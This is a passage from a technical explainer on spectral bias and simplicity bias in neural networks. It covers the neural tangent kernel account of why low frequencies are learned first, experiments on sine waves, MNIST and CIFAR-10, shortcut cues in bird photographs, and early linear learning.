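# Spectral bias and the order in which neural networks learn simple and complex functions

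## What it means to learn simple things first

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying part of a function before the rapidly varying part. It is the best-known case of a broader tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple structure in their data before complicated structure. Researchers have found versions of this in small networks that fit curves, in image classifiers and in language models. They have measured simplicity in several ways, which do not always agree. The order matters in practice because training data often contain more than one pattern that predicts the right answer, and a network that learns the simpler pattern first may not go on to learn the others.

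### Networks, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ (the pixels of an image, say) into an output, usually a score for each possible answer. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, or weights: a few hundred to many billions of numbers that fix what the function does. Training starts from random weights and a set of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its right answer $y_i$. The loss measures how wrong the network is on them:

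$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is near zero for a good answer and grows as the answer gets worse. Gradient descent finds the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and steps the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Most networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

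These formulas don't specify an order. The loss only adds up errors, and if some errors vanish before others, it is because gradient descent shrinks them at different speeds. Researchers observe this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen steps, and running each one on new inputs. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe every model as a snapshot of a process that changes over time, and object that much research on AI examines only the finished product.

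### Two cues that agree until they don't

Suppose a network has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and in the training set every waterbird happens to stand in front of water and every landbird in front of trees or grass. Two properties of the image predict the label: the bird's shape, which is the cue the designers intend the network to use, and the background, which is a proxy cue. A network that uses either one alone can bring the training loss to zero, so we can't tell from the loss which cue it uses. The cues conflict in a photograph of a duck on a lawn, where the shape indicates a waterbird and the background indicates a landbird.

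The network's answer depends on something other than its training performance, and the order of learning is an obvious possible cause. Perhaps the background is easier to learn, so the network fits it within the first few hundred steps, the errors disappear, and no gradient remains for learning about beaks and feet. Or perhaps the network learns the background first and then learns shape anyway. Testing checkpoints on images of ducks on lawns could distinguish between these possibilities.

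*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about software that predicts which algorithm will do best on a given problem, formalizes the distinction by splitting the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. The spurious feature adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. This definition is stricter than the bird example needs. If shape already determines every training label, the background adds no information and would not count as spurious, yet a network could still rely on it entirely. Defining a proxy cue as one that agrees with the intended cue in training but can disagree with it elsewhere covers both cases.

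### Patterns before noise

Modern interest in learning order goes back to a question about memorisation. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can fit completely random labels, so they have enough capacity to memorise real data too. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks do memorise real data in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They took MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and replaced some of the images or labels with noise.

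One experiment trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starts. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and misclassified others nearly every time. On random images, the examples differed about as much as chance would predict. If the network were memorising each example separately, all of them should be equally hard, so the easy ones presumably share patterns that it finds quickly. Another experiment scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy on both the training set and held-out images. Held-out accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, then fell as it went on to fit the wrong ones.

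The 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning* offers one explanation. Examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while mislabelled examples push them in inconsistent directions and largely cancel out. Early in training, the weights therefore move mostly toward fitting the shared pattern.

This result doesn't settle whether a network learns the duck's background or its shape first, though it is sometimes cited as if it did. Random labels have no pattern, while background and shape are both patterns, and a network that fits patterns before noise may still have no preference between two patterns. Arpit and colleagues did include a rough measure of complexity, the fraction of images whose predicted label flips under a tiny change to the pixels, and it rose during training on both real data and noise. But predicting which of two real cues a network learns first requires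 a definition of "simple" that applies to cues.

### Three measures of "simple"

**Frequency of the function.** Almost any function can be written as a sum of waves,

$$f(x)\propto\int \tilde f(k)\,e^{ik\cdot x}\,dk,$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the amount of the wave with frequency $k$. Small $k$ means a long wave, so the output changes gradually as the input moves; large $k$ means that the output swings back and forth over short distances. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, gave spectral bias its name and defined it as a difference in speed: gradient descent fits the low-frequency part of the target sooner. They also connected it to the earlier memorisation result. Random noise contains all frequencies, high ones included, so a network with a spectral bias should fit part of it late.

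In spectral bias, "frequency" describes the function a network computes, which is distinct from the frequencies within an image. A photograph of a finely striped shirt contains high image frequencies, but a network whose output rises steadily with the strength of the stripes computes a low-frequency function of that photograph. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) separates the two when measuring real image classifiers, and finds that the networks' spectral bias is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images.

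**Closeness to a linear classifier.** A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the input values and compares it with a threshold, so its decision boundary is flat. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's success such a classifier can account for. Write $F$ for the network's prediction, $L$ for the linear classifier's prediction and $Y$ for the true label. Their measure is

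$$\mu_Y(F;L)=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L).$$

The first term is the information that the network's prediction gives about the label. The second is the information it still gives once we know the linear classifier's prediction. When the second term is near zero, the network's prediction gives almost no information about the label beyond what the linear classifier's gives.

This claim is about predictions on typical data. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the network's decision boundary may be very complex even while a linear classifier explains its performance. They also say the correct measure of complexity is unclear, and suspect that it depends on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights.

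**Order of the input statistics.** This measure classifies statistics of the data by how many pixels they combine. The mean brightness of each pixel within each class is a first-order statistic. The covariance of two pixels, which measures how much they brighten and darken together, is second-order. Statistics that combine three or more pixels are higher-order, and an object's outline depends heavily on them. In the bird example, a background of blue water shifts the class means more than a duck does, because the duck may appear anywhere in the frame and face either way. The background is therefore probably the simpler cue by this measure.

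Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, turned the idea into two tests of whether a network uses statistics only up to some order. The first test alters images of class A to give them the low-order statistics of class B, for instance by recolouring a dog until its pixels have the distribution found in goldfish pictures. A network that uses only those statistics should classify the altered images as B. The second test uses synthetic images that match a class in its low-order statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. The network should do at least as well on these as on real images. Both tests also apply to text, because the frequencies of short runs of words or tokens are moments of the encoded sequence.

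### Why the measures come apart

The clearest demonstration that a network can become more complex by one measure but not by another uses a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) trained one to separate two classes of points whose informative coordinates fill two rectangles. A perceptron can only draw a straight boundary, so it never became more complex as measured by closeness to a linear classifier. But it did use increasingly complex statistics. The angle of its boundary depended at first only on the means of the two classes, then on means and covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics too, and accuracy improved along the way.

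A task can be simple in frequency and fairly simple in its statistics while being far from linear. For example, one class might be packed tightly around a point and another scattered widely and symmetrically around the same point. Second-order statistics tell them apart, and so does the distance from the centre, which is a smooth, slowly varying function. A straight boundary does badly because if it keeps the tight cluster on one side, at least half of the scattered class lies there as well. A function can also be simple by the linear measure and complex by the spectral one, if it agrees with a linear classifier at the data points but oscillates rapidly between them.

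Refinetti and colleagues conclude that learning increasingly complex functions and learning increasingly complex statistics are related, but that neither directly implies the other. Biderman and colleagues likewise do not regard spectral and distributional bias as straightforward generalisations of each other, since spectral bias concerns the Fourier decomposition of the learned function and distributional bias concerns the moments of the data. They suggest that the two might be unified if networks are biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often in their training data, and if nature, or the way people collect data, makes those patterns low-order and low-frequency. This conjecture would explain why the measures so often agree on real images.

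Other measures of simplicity include how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input and how many flat pieces make up the function. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) list both among several "inequivalent notions of simplicity" in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) mentions another measure, the gap in accuracy between spurious and invariant features. That measure is best avoided here because if "simple" means "whatever cue the network relied on", the claim that networks rely on simple cues is true by definition.

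### Three claims that sound alike

"Networks prefer simple functions" can mean at least three things. For the birds, they are:

- Early in training, the network goes by the background.
- The finished network goes by the background.
- Before any training, most random settings of the weights already give functions that respond more to background than to shape.

Only the first claim is about learning order, and testing it requires checkpoints saved during training. Testing the second requires the final weights and images on which the cues disagree. The third can be tested on an untrained network. Any of the three could be true without the others, but researchers use "simplicity bias" for all of them. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* defines it as a preference present even before training, while Refinetti and colleagues apply the term to theories in which networks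 start simple and become more complex only as the data require.

The preference for simple functions exists before training, but how much of it remains after training varies. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient descent with randomly sampling weights that fit the training set, and found that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6% depending on that scale, although every network fitted over 99.5% of its training data. A well-tuned training recipe eliminated the difference.

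There is some evidence that networks still use what they learned first at the end of training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the linear classifier a network resembles early on continues to explain as much of its performance until training error reaches zero. But they measured this on data like the training data, where a proxy cue such as background and an intended cue such as shape would still agree, so a network that had switched from background to shape would get the same score.

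The features a trained network uses can also change even when the same features remain easy to learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total description includes both a rule and the data that the rule fails to predict. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to make up the difference. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the networks followed this pattern, moving from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew.

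*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an experiment on bird photographs in which a network fitted an artificial shortcut label more slowly than the true label early in training, yet its test predictions ended up closer to the shortcut. The true label's early lead came from the class proportions. Most of the birds were landbirds, and before the network had learned to tell the birds apart, it classified every bird as a landbird, which happened to match the true labels better than the shortcut labels.

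## Why networks fit low frequencies before high ones

Spectral bias has a better-developed theory than any other pattern in the order in which networks learn. For a very wide network, we can calculate how quickly the error at each frequency shrinks and compare the result with what real networks do.

For a function of one variable $z$ that runs from 0 to 1, the sum of waves takes a simple form:

$$f(z)=\sum_{k} A_k\sin(2\pi kz+\varphi_k).$$

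The frequency $k$ is the whole number of cycles that fit into the interval. The amplitude $A_k$ is the height of the wave, and the phase $\varphi_k$ slides it sideways. Researchers find $A_k$ by multiplying $f$ by a sine and a cosine of frequency $k$ and averaging each product over the interval; every other frequency averages out to zero. This works for any function, so they can apply it to a network's output at each checkpoint to see how much of each wave the network has fitted. They can also split the error into one part per frequency in the same way.

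### Ten sine waves at once

Rahaman and colleagues built a target function by adding ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, and sampled it at 200 evenly spaced points. Their network had six layers of 256 ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained it for 80,000 steps, using all the points at every step to avoid noise from random batches. They measured the ten amplitudes in its output every 100 steps and found that the network learned the low frequencies first.

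In a second version of the experiment, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so the fastest wave contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error as the slowest. The network still learned the low frequencies first. This rules out the explanation that the network first fits whichever part of the target is largest.

Rahaman and colleagues also tested how well a trained network retains each wave when its weights are perturbed. They moved the final weights a fixed distance in each of 100 random directions and measured the amplitudes again. The high-frequency waves degraded much more than the low-frequency ones. They conclude that the weights must be finely tuned to one another to express a high frequency, so the settings that do so fill only a small volume of the weight space. Although the experiment covers only trained networks, its result is consistent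 with the order of learning, since gradient descent presumably takes longer to reach a smaller region.

The next experiments used MNIST. Rahaman and colleagues took images from two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and added a wave to the labels:

$$\tau_k(x)=\tau_0(x)+\beta\sin(k\lVert x\rVert).$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the true label, $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the image treated as a list of 784 pixel values, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. They trained on the noisy labels and tested against the true ones. Low-frequency noise hurt test performance, and stronger noise hurt it more. With high-frequency noise, the lowest test loss during training hardly depended on $\beta$. The loss reached this low point early, then rose as the network fit the noise. Arpit and colleagues had seen the same pattern with scrambled labels, but this experiment also controlled the frequency of the noise.

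Rahaman and colleagues wanted to check that the test loss reached its minimum before the network learned the high frequencies. This required a spectrum for a function of 784 variables, and as a substitute they used a family of functions on the MNIST images, ordered from smooth to rapidly varying. At about the 200th iteration, the test loss was at its lowest and the network's spectrum matched that of the true labels. After that, the network fit the noise.

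A second group found the effect at the same time, according to *Spectral methods* (2026), and named it the frequency principle. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, reported it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in VGG16, a deep image classifier. They contrast it with the Jacobi method, a standard way to solve the equations of physics by repeated correction, which removes high-frequency error first. They trace the effect to the smoothness of the usual activation functions (a later section covers others). They also use it to explain the well-known failure of networks to generalise well on the parity function, which indicates whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so parity is about as high-frequency as a function can be.

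### The kernel explanation

The main explanation follows from asking how a training step on one example changes the output on another. Write the error on example $i$ as $r_i=f_\theta(x_i)-y_i$ and take the loss to be $\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$. If the steps are small, we can treat training as continuous, and gradient descent moves the weights at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\sum_j r_j\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j).$$

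By the chain rule, the output on $x_i$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f_\theta(x_i)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,r_j,\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x').$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the network's outputs on two inputs depend on the weights in similar ways, so a step that corrects one output also moves the other. The targets $y_i$ are fixed, so the errors change at the same rate as the outputs. Collecting the errors into a vector $r$ gives $dr/dt=-\eta Kr$, where $K$ is now a matrix with a row and a column for each training example.

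In general $K$ changes as the weights move, and this equation has no simple solution. In a very wide network, however, small changes to each weight are enough to change the output a lot, so $K$ stays almost where it started. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that $K$ stays fixed in the limit of infinite width.

Suppose, then, that $K$ is constant. It is a symmetric matrix, so there are directions $v_k$ that it only stretches: $Kv_k=\lambda_kv_k$. These are the modes, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are never negative. Write the error as a sum of modes, $r=\sum_k c_kv_k$. Each coefficient then obeys an equation of its own, $dc_k/dt=-\eta\lambda_kc_k$, with the solution

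$$c_k(t)=c_k(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_kt}.$$

The modes decay independently. Each loses a fixed share of its remaining error per step, and that share depends only on its eigenvalue, not on its starting size $c_k(0)$. This would explain why larger amplitudes did not help the fast waves in the experiment above.

It remains to show that the modes are waves and that fast waves have small eigenvalues. Place the inputs evenly around a circle. For a standard ReLU network, $K$ then depends only on the angle $u$ between two inputs; call it $\kappa(u)$. Applying it to a wave of frequency $k$ gives the same wave back, multiplied by a number:

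$$\int\kappa(\theta-\theta')\cos(k\theta')\,d\theta'=\lambda_k\cos(k\theta),\qquad \lambda_k=\int\kappa(u)\cos(ku)\,du.$$

Correcting the network's output at one point also changes it at neighbouring points. These changes add up when the error is a long wave, because the neighbours need a correction in the same direction. They mostly cancel when the error is a short wave, because points half a wavelength away need the opposite correction. *Spectral methods* states that the modes are Fourier waves when the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs and the data are uniform.

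How steeply $\lambda_k$ falls depends on the shape of $\kappa$. For a two-layer ReLU network with bias terms (constants that each unit adds to its input), $\kappa(u)$ is proportional to $(1+\cos u)(\pi-|u|)$, which is a broad bump with a kink at $u=0$. The kink makes the eigenvalues fall roughly as $1/k^2$, and a smoother bump would make them fall faster.

### A worked example

Let $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ and $\eta=0.01$. The error in mode $k$ halves when $e^{-\eta\lambda_kt}=\tfrac12$, that is, after $t=k^2\ln 2/\eta\approx 69.3\,k^2$ steps.

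| Frequency $k$ | Eigenvalue | Steps to halve the error | Error left after 1,733 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69 | 0.000003% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1,733 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 6,931 | 84% |

When the network has learned half of the $k=5$ wave, it has learned all of the $k=1$ wave and almost none of the $k=10$ wave. Stopping training there would leave a smoothed version of the target, which is good if the $k=10$ wave was noise and bad if it was signal.

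We can use the same law for a rough check on the second version of the sine-wave experiment. Going from $k=5$ to $k=50$ divides the eigenvalue by 100 and multiplied the amplitude by only 10, so even in absolute terms the error in the fast wave would start falling at a tenth of the speed. (The match can't be exact. The inputs there lay on an interval, and Rahaman and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight.)

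### Does the rate hold up?

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues for the circle, then measured how long real networks had to train on a single pure wave before the error fell to 5% of its starting value. The theory predicts that this time grows as $k^2$, where $k$ is the wave's frequency. The measured exponents were 2.15 and 1.94 for two-layer networks without and with bias, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections. With a classification loss in place of squared error, the exponent was 2.34. The agreement is close given that the theory strictly applies only to extremely wide two-layer networks, and the deep ones had 256 units per layer.

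The $1/k^2$ law is less exact for the slowest waves. In the formula that Basri and colleagues derive for networks with bias, the eigenvalue at $k=1$ is about 56 times the one at $k=5$, compared with 25 times in the worked example. They also train a network on the sum of two waves, with $k=4$ and $k=14$. The network fit the slower wave after 50 epochs but took about 22,000 to fit both. The $k^2$ law alone would give a factor of about 12 between these times, so the experiment is better used to illustrate the order of learning than to test its rate.

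Their analysis also includes an exception to low before high, which comes from the eigenvalues just as the rule does. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms can't represent any odd frequency from 3 upwards. This is because a ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value. On the circle, the straight line contributes only the wave with $k=1$, and the absolute value is the same at opposite points, so it contributes only even frequencies. The network therefore learns $\cos 4\theta$ but never learns $\cos 3\theta$.

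In another demonstration, they left a gap in the training data and looked at how a deep network filled it. The network bridged the gap with a slow wave instead of a more direct curve, because the direct curve, though it looked smooth, contained some high frequencies. This preference matters most where the data do not determine the answer, as with photographs in which two cues disagree.

### Dimension, density and the shape of the data

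Real inputs have more than one dimension. On a sphere, the counterparts of sine waves are the spherical harmonics, whose degree $k$ corresponds to frequency. For the ordinary sphere, Basri and colleagues predicted that training time grows as $k^3$ and measured exponents between 2.74 and 3.13. For higher dimensions, they put the growth at roughly $k^d$. If $d$ is the dimension of the sphere, this conflicts with their $k^3$ result for the ordinary sphere, where $d=2$.

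*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) gives a different formula that does fit. It shows that for degrees $k$ much larger than $d$, the eigenvalues are at least of order $k^{-(d+1)}$. The exponent is therefore 2 for the circle and 3 for the ordinary sphere, in line with both sets of measurements. Under this formula, the penalty on high frequencies gets steeper as the dimension increases.

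For images the opposite case applies, because $d$ is in the hundreds or thousands and the degree is small. Cao and colleagues give the bound $d^{-(k-1)}$ for this case, so each further degree multiplies the training time by about $d$. For inputs with 784 pixels, going from degree 2 to degree 4 would multiply it by roughly 600,000. The increase is so large because a space with many dimensions has very many independent functions even of low degree, and $n$ examples can't determine more than $n$ of them.

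Their main theorem concerns the part of the error in the leading modes. For any target, given enough examples and a wide enough network, $T$ steps of gradient descent shrink this part at least as fast as $(1-\lambda)^T$, down to a small remainder, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue among those modes. A component with a small eigenvalue takes longer to learn and requires more examples and a wider network, so a narrow network may fit the low-frequency components of a target and never fit the high-frequency ones.

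All of this assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly, which photographs don't. Cao and colleagues tried three uneven distributions: one with three quarters of the points on one half of the sphere, a lopsided Gaussian, and a mixture of three lopsided Gaussians. The harmonics are not exactly the modes of the kernel for such data, but the network still learned the low-degree harmonics first in all three cases.

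Density also independently affects how fast a network learns. In the equation for $dr/dt$, each training example near $x_i$ contributes to the change at $x_i$, so the network learns faster where examples are crowded together. Basri and colleagues analysed this case in 2020 and, according to Fridovich-Keil, found that partway through training the learned function contains higher frequencies where the samples are denser. A network can therefore be learning fine details in one part of its input space while it has only a rough outline elsewhere.

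The shape of the data also affects how easily a network learns high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 points along a closed curve in the plane and trained a network to reproduce a signal that oscillated up to 200 times around the curve. The curve was either a circle or a flower with up to 20 petals, and more petals made the high frequencies easier to learn. The network computes a function of position in the plane. Because the flower winds in and out, a function that varies fairly slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve. A signal's frequency therefore depends on whether it is measured along the curve or across the plane. If natural images lie on a crumpled surface within the space of all possible images, as many researchers suspect, then a distinction that looks intricate along that surface may still be easy for the network to learn, and the factor of 600,000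 does not predict how networks learn real photographs.

### An argument that does not need the kernel

Rahaman and colleagues explain the order differently, starting from the functions a ReLU network can express. These functions consist of flat pieces joined along creases, and the paper proves that their spectrum falls off as a power of the frequency $k$. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, the amplitude falls as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost every direction. In the few directions at right angles to the creases, it can fall as slowly as $k^{-2}$.

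These statements concern very high frequencies, and a network can still have large amplitudes at moderately high ones if the constant multiplying the power is large. Rahaman and colleagues show that this constant is at most the number of flat pieces times the function's steepest slope, and that the steepest slope is at most the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Since weights grow only gradually under gradient descent, the network would fit high frequencies only after its weights had grown enough. In the sine-wave experiment, the weight matrices did grow as the network learned the faster waves.

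A second step deals with speed. Let $\tilde h(k)$ be the error at frequency $k$. It changes only because the weights change, so

$$\left|\frac{d\tilde h(k)}{dt}\right|=\left|\frac{d\tilde f(k)}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}\right|=O(k^{-\Delta}),\qquad 1\le\Delta\le d.$$

The rate at which the weights move, $d\theta/dt$, does not depend on the frequency $k$. All the dependence on $k$ comes from the other factor, the sensitivity of the wave to the weights, which falls at most one power of $k$ more slowly than the spectrum. The error at high frequencies can therefore change only slowly.

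This argument doesn't require enormous width or evenly spread data, and it still holds if the kernel changes. But it gives only an upper limit on the speed, so it can't be used to predict how long a particular wave will take, or to derive a result as precise as $k^2$. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the same kind of reasoning to general deep networks, with separate results for the initial, intermediate and final stages of training. There too, the smoothness of the network implies a decay rate in the frequency domain.

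### When the features change during training

When the kernel is fixed, the network never learns new features. The gradients $\nabla_\theta f$ that define $K$ keep their values from random initialization, and training only finds the best way to combine them. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the feature-learning regime, the hidden units change what they respond to, and the kernel changes with them.

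The equation $dr/dt=-\eta K(t)\,r$ still holds at every moment, but the eigenvalues and modes now change during training. A component that was very slow to learn at the start may speed up once some hidden units have aligned with it, and the eigenvalues at initialisation then no longer predict when each component will be learned. The kernel account also predicts smooth exponential decay for every mode, but real networks sometimes stall and then improve abruptly. The next section connects this behaviour with saddles.

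It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that all their results are for the lazy regime, and call an analysis beyond it an important direction for future work. Basri and colleagues take their measured exponents as a sign that the theory applies to real, "albeit simple", networks, and leave large systems as an open question. Their tasks were single waves on a circle or a sphere, where a network probably gains little from learning new features. It may gain more from them in tasks such as recognising objects in images.

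This theory also doesn't by itself predict which cue a network will rely on. If background and shape agree on every training photograph, they are a single target in the equation, and the eigenvalues determine how fast the network fits it. How the network then classifies a duck on a lawn depends on how the kernel extends the fit to new images. Predicting that would require working out which modes resemble "water in the background" and which resemble "beak".

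### Measuring frequency in image classifiers

Computing the Fourier transform of an image classifier directly is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a grid with only two values for each number would contain $2^{3072}$ images. Fridovich-Keil's team therefore used two indirect measurements.

The first paper extends the noisy-label experiment to ten classes. It takes some of the probability away from the correct class and shares it equally among all ten, with the amount varying as a sine wave of the image's norm $\lVert x\rVert$. It then trains a network on these noisy labels and tests it on new images against both the noisy and the original labels. The network has started to learn the wave when it begins to do better on the noisy labels. Modern convolutional networks learned low-frequency waves almost immediately, but did not learn waves above a certain frequency within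 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily.

This method requires altering the labels and training a new network for every frequency. The second method works on any finished model or checkpoint. The team faded one test image into another in 50 to 100 small steps, recorded the network's output at each step, and computed how much of the output's variation lay above a set frequency. They did this for pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes.

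As training on CIFAR-10 went on, the network's output became higher in frequency along paths between classes and lower in frequency along paths within a class. So the function grows more complicated during training only in the regions between classes. The gap between these two frequencies was wider in more accurate networks, whether the accuracy came from longer training, a better architecture, more data, better augmentation (altered copies of the training images) or training a network on the outputs of an earlier copy of itself.

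On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gap between the frequency within classes and the frequency between them also widened during training. The frequency within classes fell for some architectures and rose for others, though more slowly than the frequency between classes. It probably rose because ImageNet classes are more diverse, since ResNet50, which the team examined closely, had higher frequencies within the more diverse classes.

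I put somewhat less weight on the fading method than on the label noise. An image halfway between a truck and a frog is unlike anything in the data, so we may learn little from the network's output there about how it treats photographs. The team suggests that paths made with generative models, which would stay closer to natural images, could be an improvement.

Researchers can also vary the label noise's function frequency and image frequency independently, the two kinds of frequency distinguished in the striped shirt example. Adding broad stripes to an image moves it in a direction of low image frequency, while adding fine stripes moves it in a direction of high image frequency. Fridovich-Keil's team kept the noise's function frequency at 0.038 and varied the direction. Networks learned the noise most readily along directions of low, but not zero, image frequency.

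Under the kernel theory, the density of the data could explain this. Natural images differ mostly in their broad patterns of light and dark, so training examples sample those directions more thoroughly. The team also mentions two other possible causes, the small size of the fine components in natural images and the convolutional architecture, but doesn't decide between the three. A fine-texture cue may therefore be slow to learn even if it requires only a simple function.

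### Low frequencies, or whatever the data favour?

If a network learns components with larger eigenvalues first, it learns low frequencies before high ones only because low frequencies usually have larger eigenvalues. Two papers from 2026 develop this idea.

*General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (Wang and Gu, 2026) studies models that add up a fixed set of functions and train only the coefficients. These are not neural networks, but a very wide network with a frozen kernel behaves much like such a model. Wang and Gu point out that a model may show little of a high frequency either because it learns that frequency slowly or because it can't represent it at all. They define a capacity $\ell_k$, the share of a wave of frequency $k$ that the model can represent, and a speed $\bar\lambda_k$, the average eigenvalue over that share. The product $\ell_k\bar\lambda_k$ is the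 strength with which training reduces the error at frequency $k$. The sensitivity argument of Rahaman and colleagues concerns a product of this kind, so on its own it can't distinguish slow learning from an inability to represent the frequency.

After 2,000 training steps, the low-frequency part of a sum of twelve polynomials had moved about four times as far, relative to the target, as its high-frequency part. Longer training would not close this gap, because twelve polynomials can't fit a high-frequency wave.

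Wang and Gu also give a case in which the model learns all frequencies at the same rate. When the fixed functions are sine and cosine waves of equal size, every eigenvalue is the same, and with their step size the error at every frequency shrinks by 1% per step. Scaling down the high-frequency waves restores the usual order, and by the same formula, scaling them up would make the model learn them first. In general, Wang and Gu prove that the model learns one wave sooner than another if the eigenvalues behind it are sufficiently larger. In common cases, the wave learned sooner is the lower-frequency one. When several waves are learned in the same training run and affect each other's errors, a large difference in their amplitudes can change the order, which cannot happen under the simple equation for separate modes.

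The other paper, *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026), relates the order of learning to the structure of the data instead of to frequency. It considers networks in the limit of infinite width, then infinite depth. In most such networks, the layers gradually make all inputs look alike or make similar inputs look unrelated. At one critical scale of the random starting weights, the layers preserve the similarities between inputs. The paper proves that the neural tangent kernel then becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this is nearly the correlation between the inputs themselves. The network therefore learns fastest the principal modes of the dataset, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation between examples.

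Their example starts with a single number as input and passes it through a layer of sine waves whose frequencies scatter around a value $\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. The eigenvalue at frequency $\omega$ is then

$$\lambda(\omega)\propto e^{-(\omega-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-(\omega+\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\mu=0$, this is largest at zero frequency and decreases as frequency increases, which produces ordinary spectral bias. If $\mu$ is well away from zero, the network learns frequencies near $\mu$ first and lower ones later.

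The proof covers networks with a frozen kernel and smooth, bounded activation functions such as sine and tanh. It doesn't cover ReLU, which the networks in most of the experiments above use. But it gives some support, at least in this limit, to the conjecture of Biderman and colleagues that networks favour whatever patterns are common in their data. From this we might guess that the background in the bird photographs lies much closer to a leading mode of the data than the beak does, because swapping a lake for a forest changes thousands of pixels together, while swapping a duck's bill for a sparrow's changes a few dozen.

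## Linear functions first, then nonlinear ones in stages

On a sphere, the lowest-degree modes are the constant function and the linear functions. A network with a spectral bias should therefore fit a constant function first, then a linear one, and only then patterns that curve or combine several inputs. Real networks follow roughly this sequence. The kernel theory explains how it begins, but in the later stages the loss often stays on long plateaus and then drops suddenly. Explaining this behavior requires a theory in which the features change.

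### How much of an early network is linear

Nakkiran and colleagues tracked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for as training went on. They used the measure introduced earlier, $\mu_Y(F;L)$, which they call performance correlation. Dividing it by $I(F;Y)$, the network's total information about the label, gives the share of that information that the linear classifier accounts for. With two equally common classes, a perfect prediction carries one bit of information about the label, and a prediction that is right 58% of the time carries about 0.02 bits.

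They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish three pairs of image classes: the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, animals from objects in CIFAR-10, and the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. A fourth task was synthetic, with 100 random inputs and a label equal to the sign of a linear function plus a sine wave in another direction. They used plain SGD with a small learning rate throughout, so that the early steps would be easy to see.

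The first phase ends when the network's prediction becomes as informative as the linear classifier's. Any two accurate classifiers agree on many examples, so a high share at that point could result from accuracy alone. As a control, Nakkiran and colleagues used a classifier that matches the linear classifier's accuracy by giving the right label part of the time and guessing at random otherwise.

| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random classifier |
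|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Linear function plus sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

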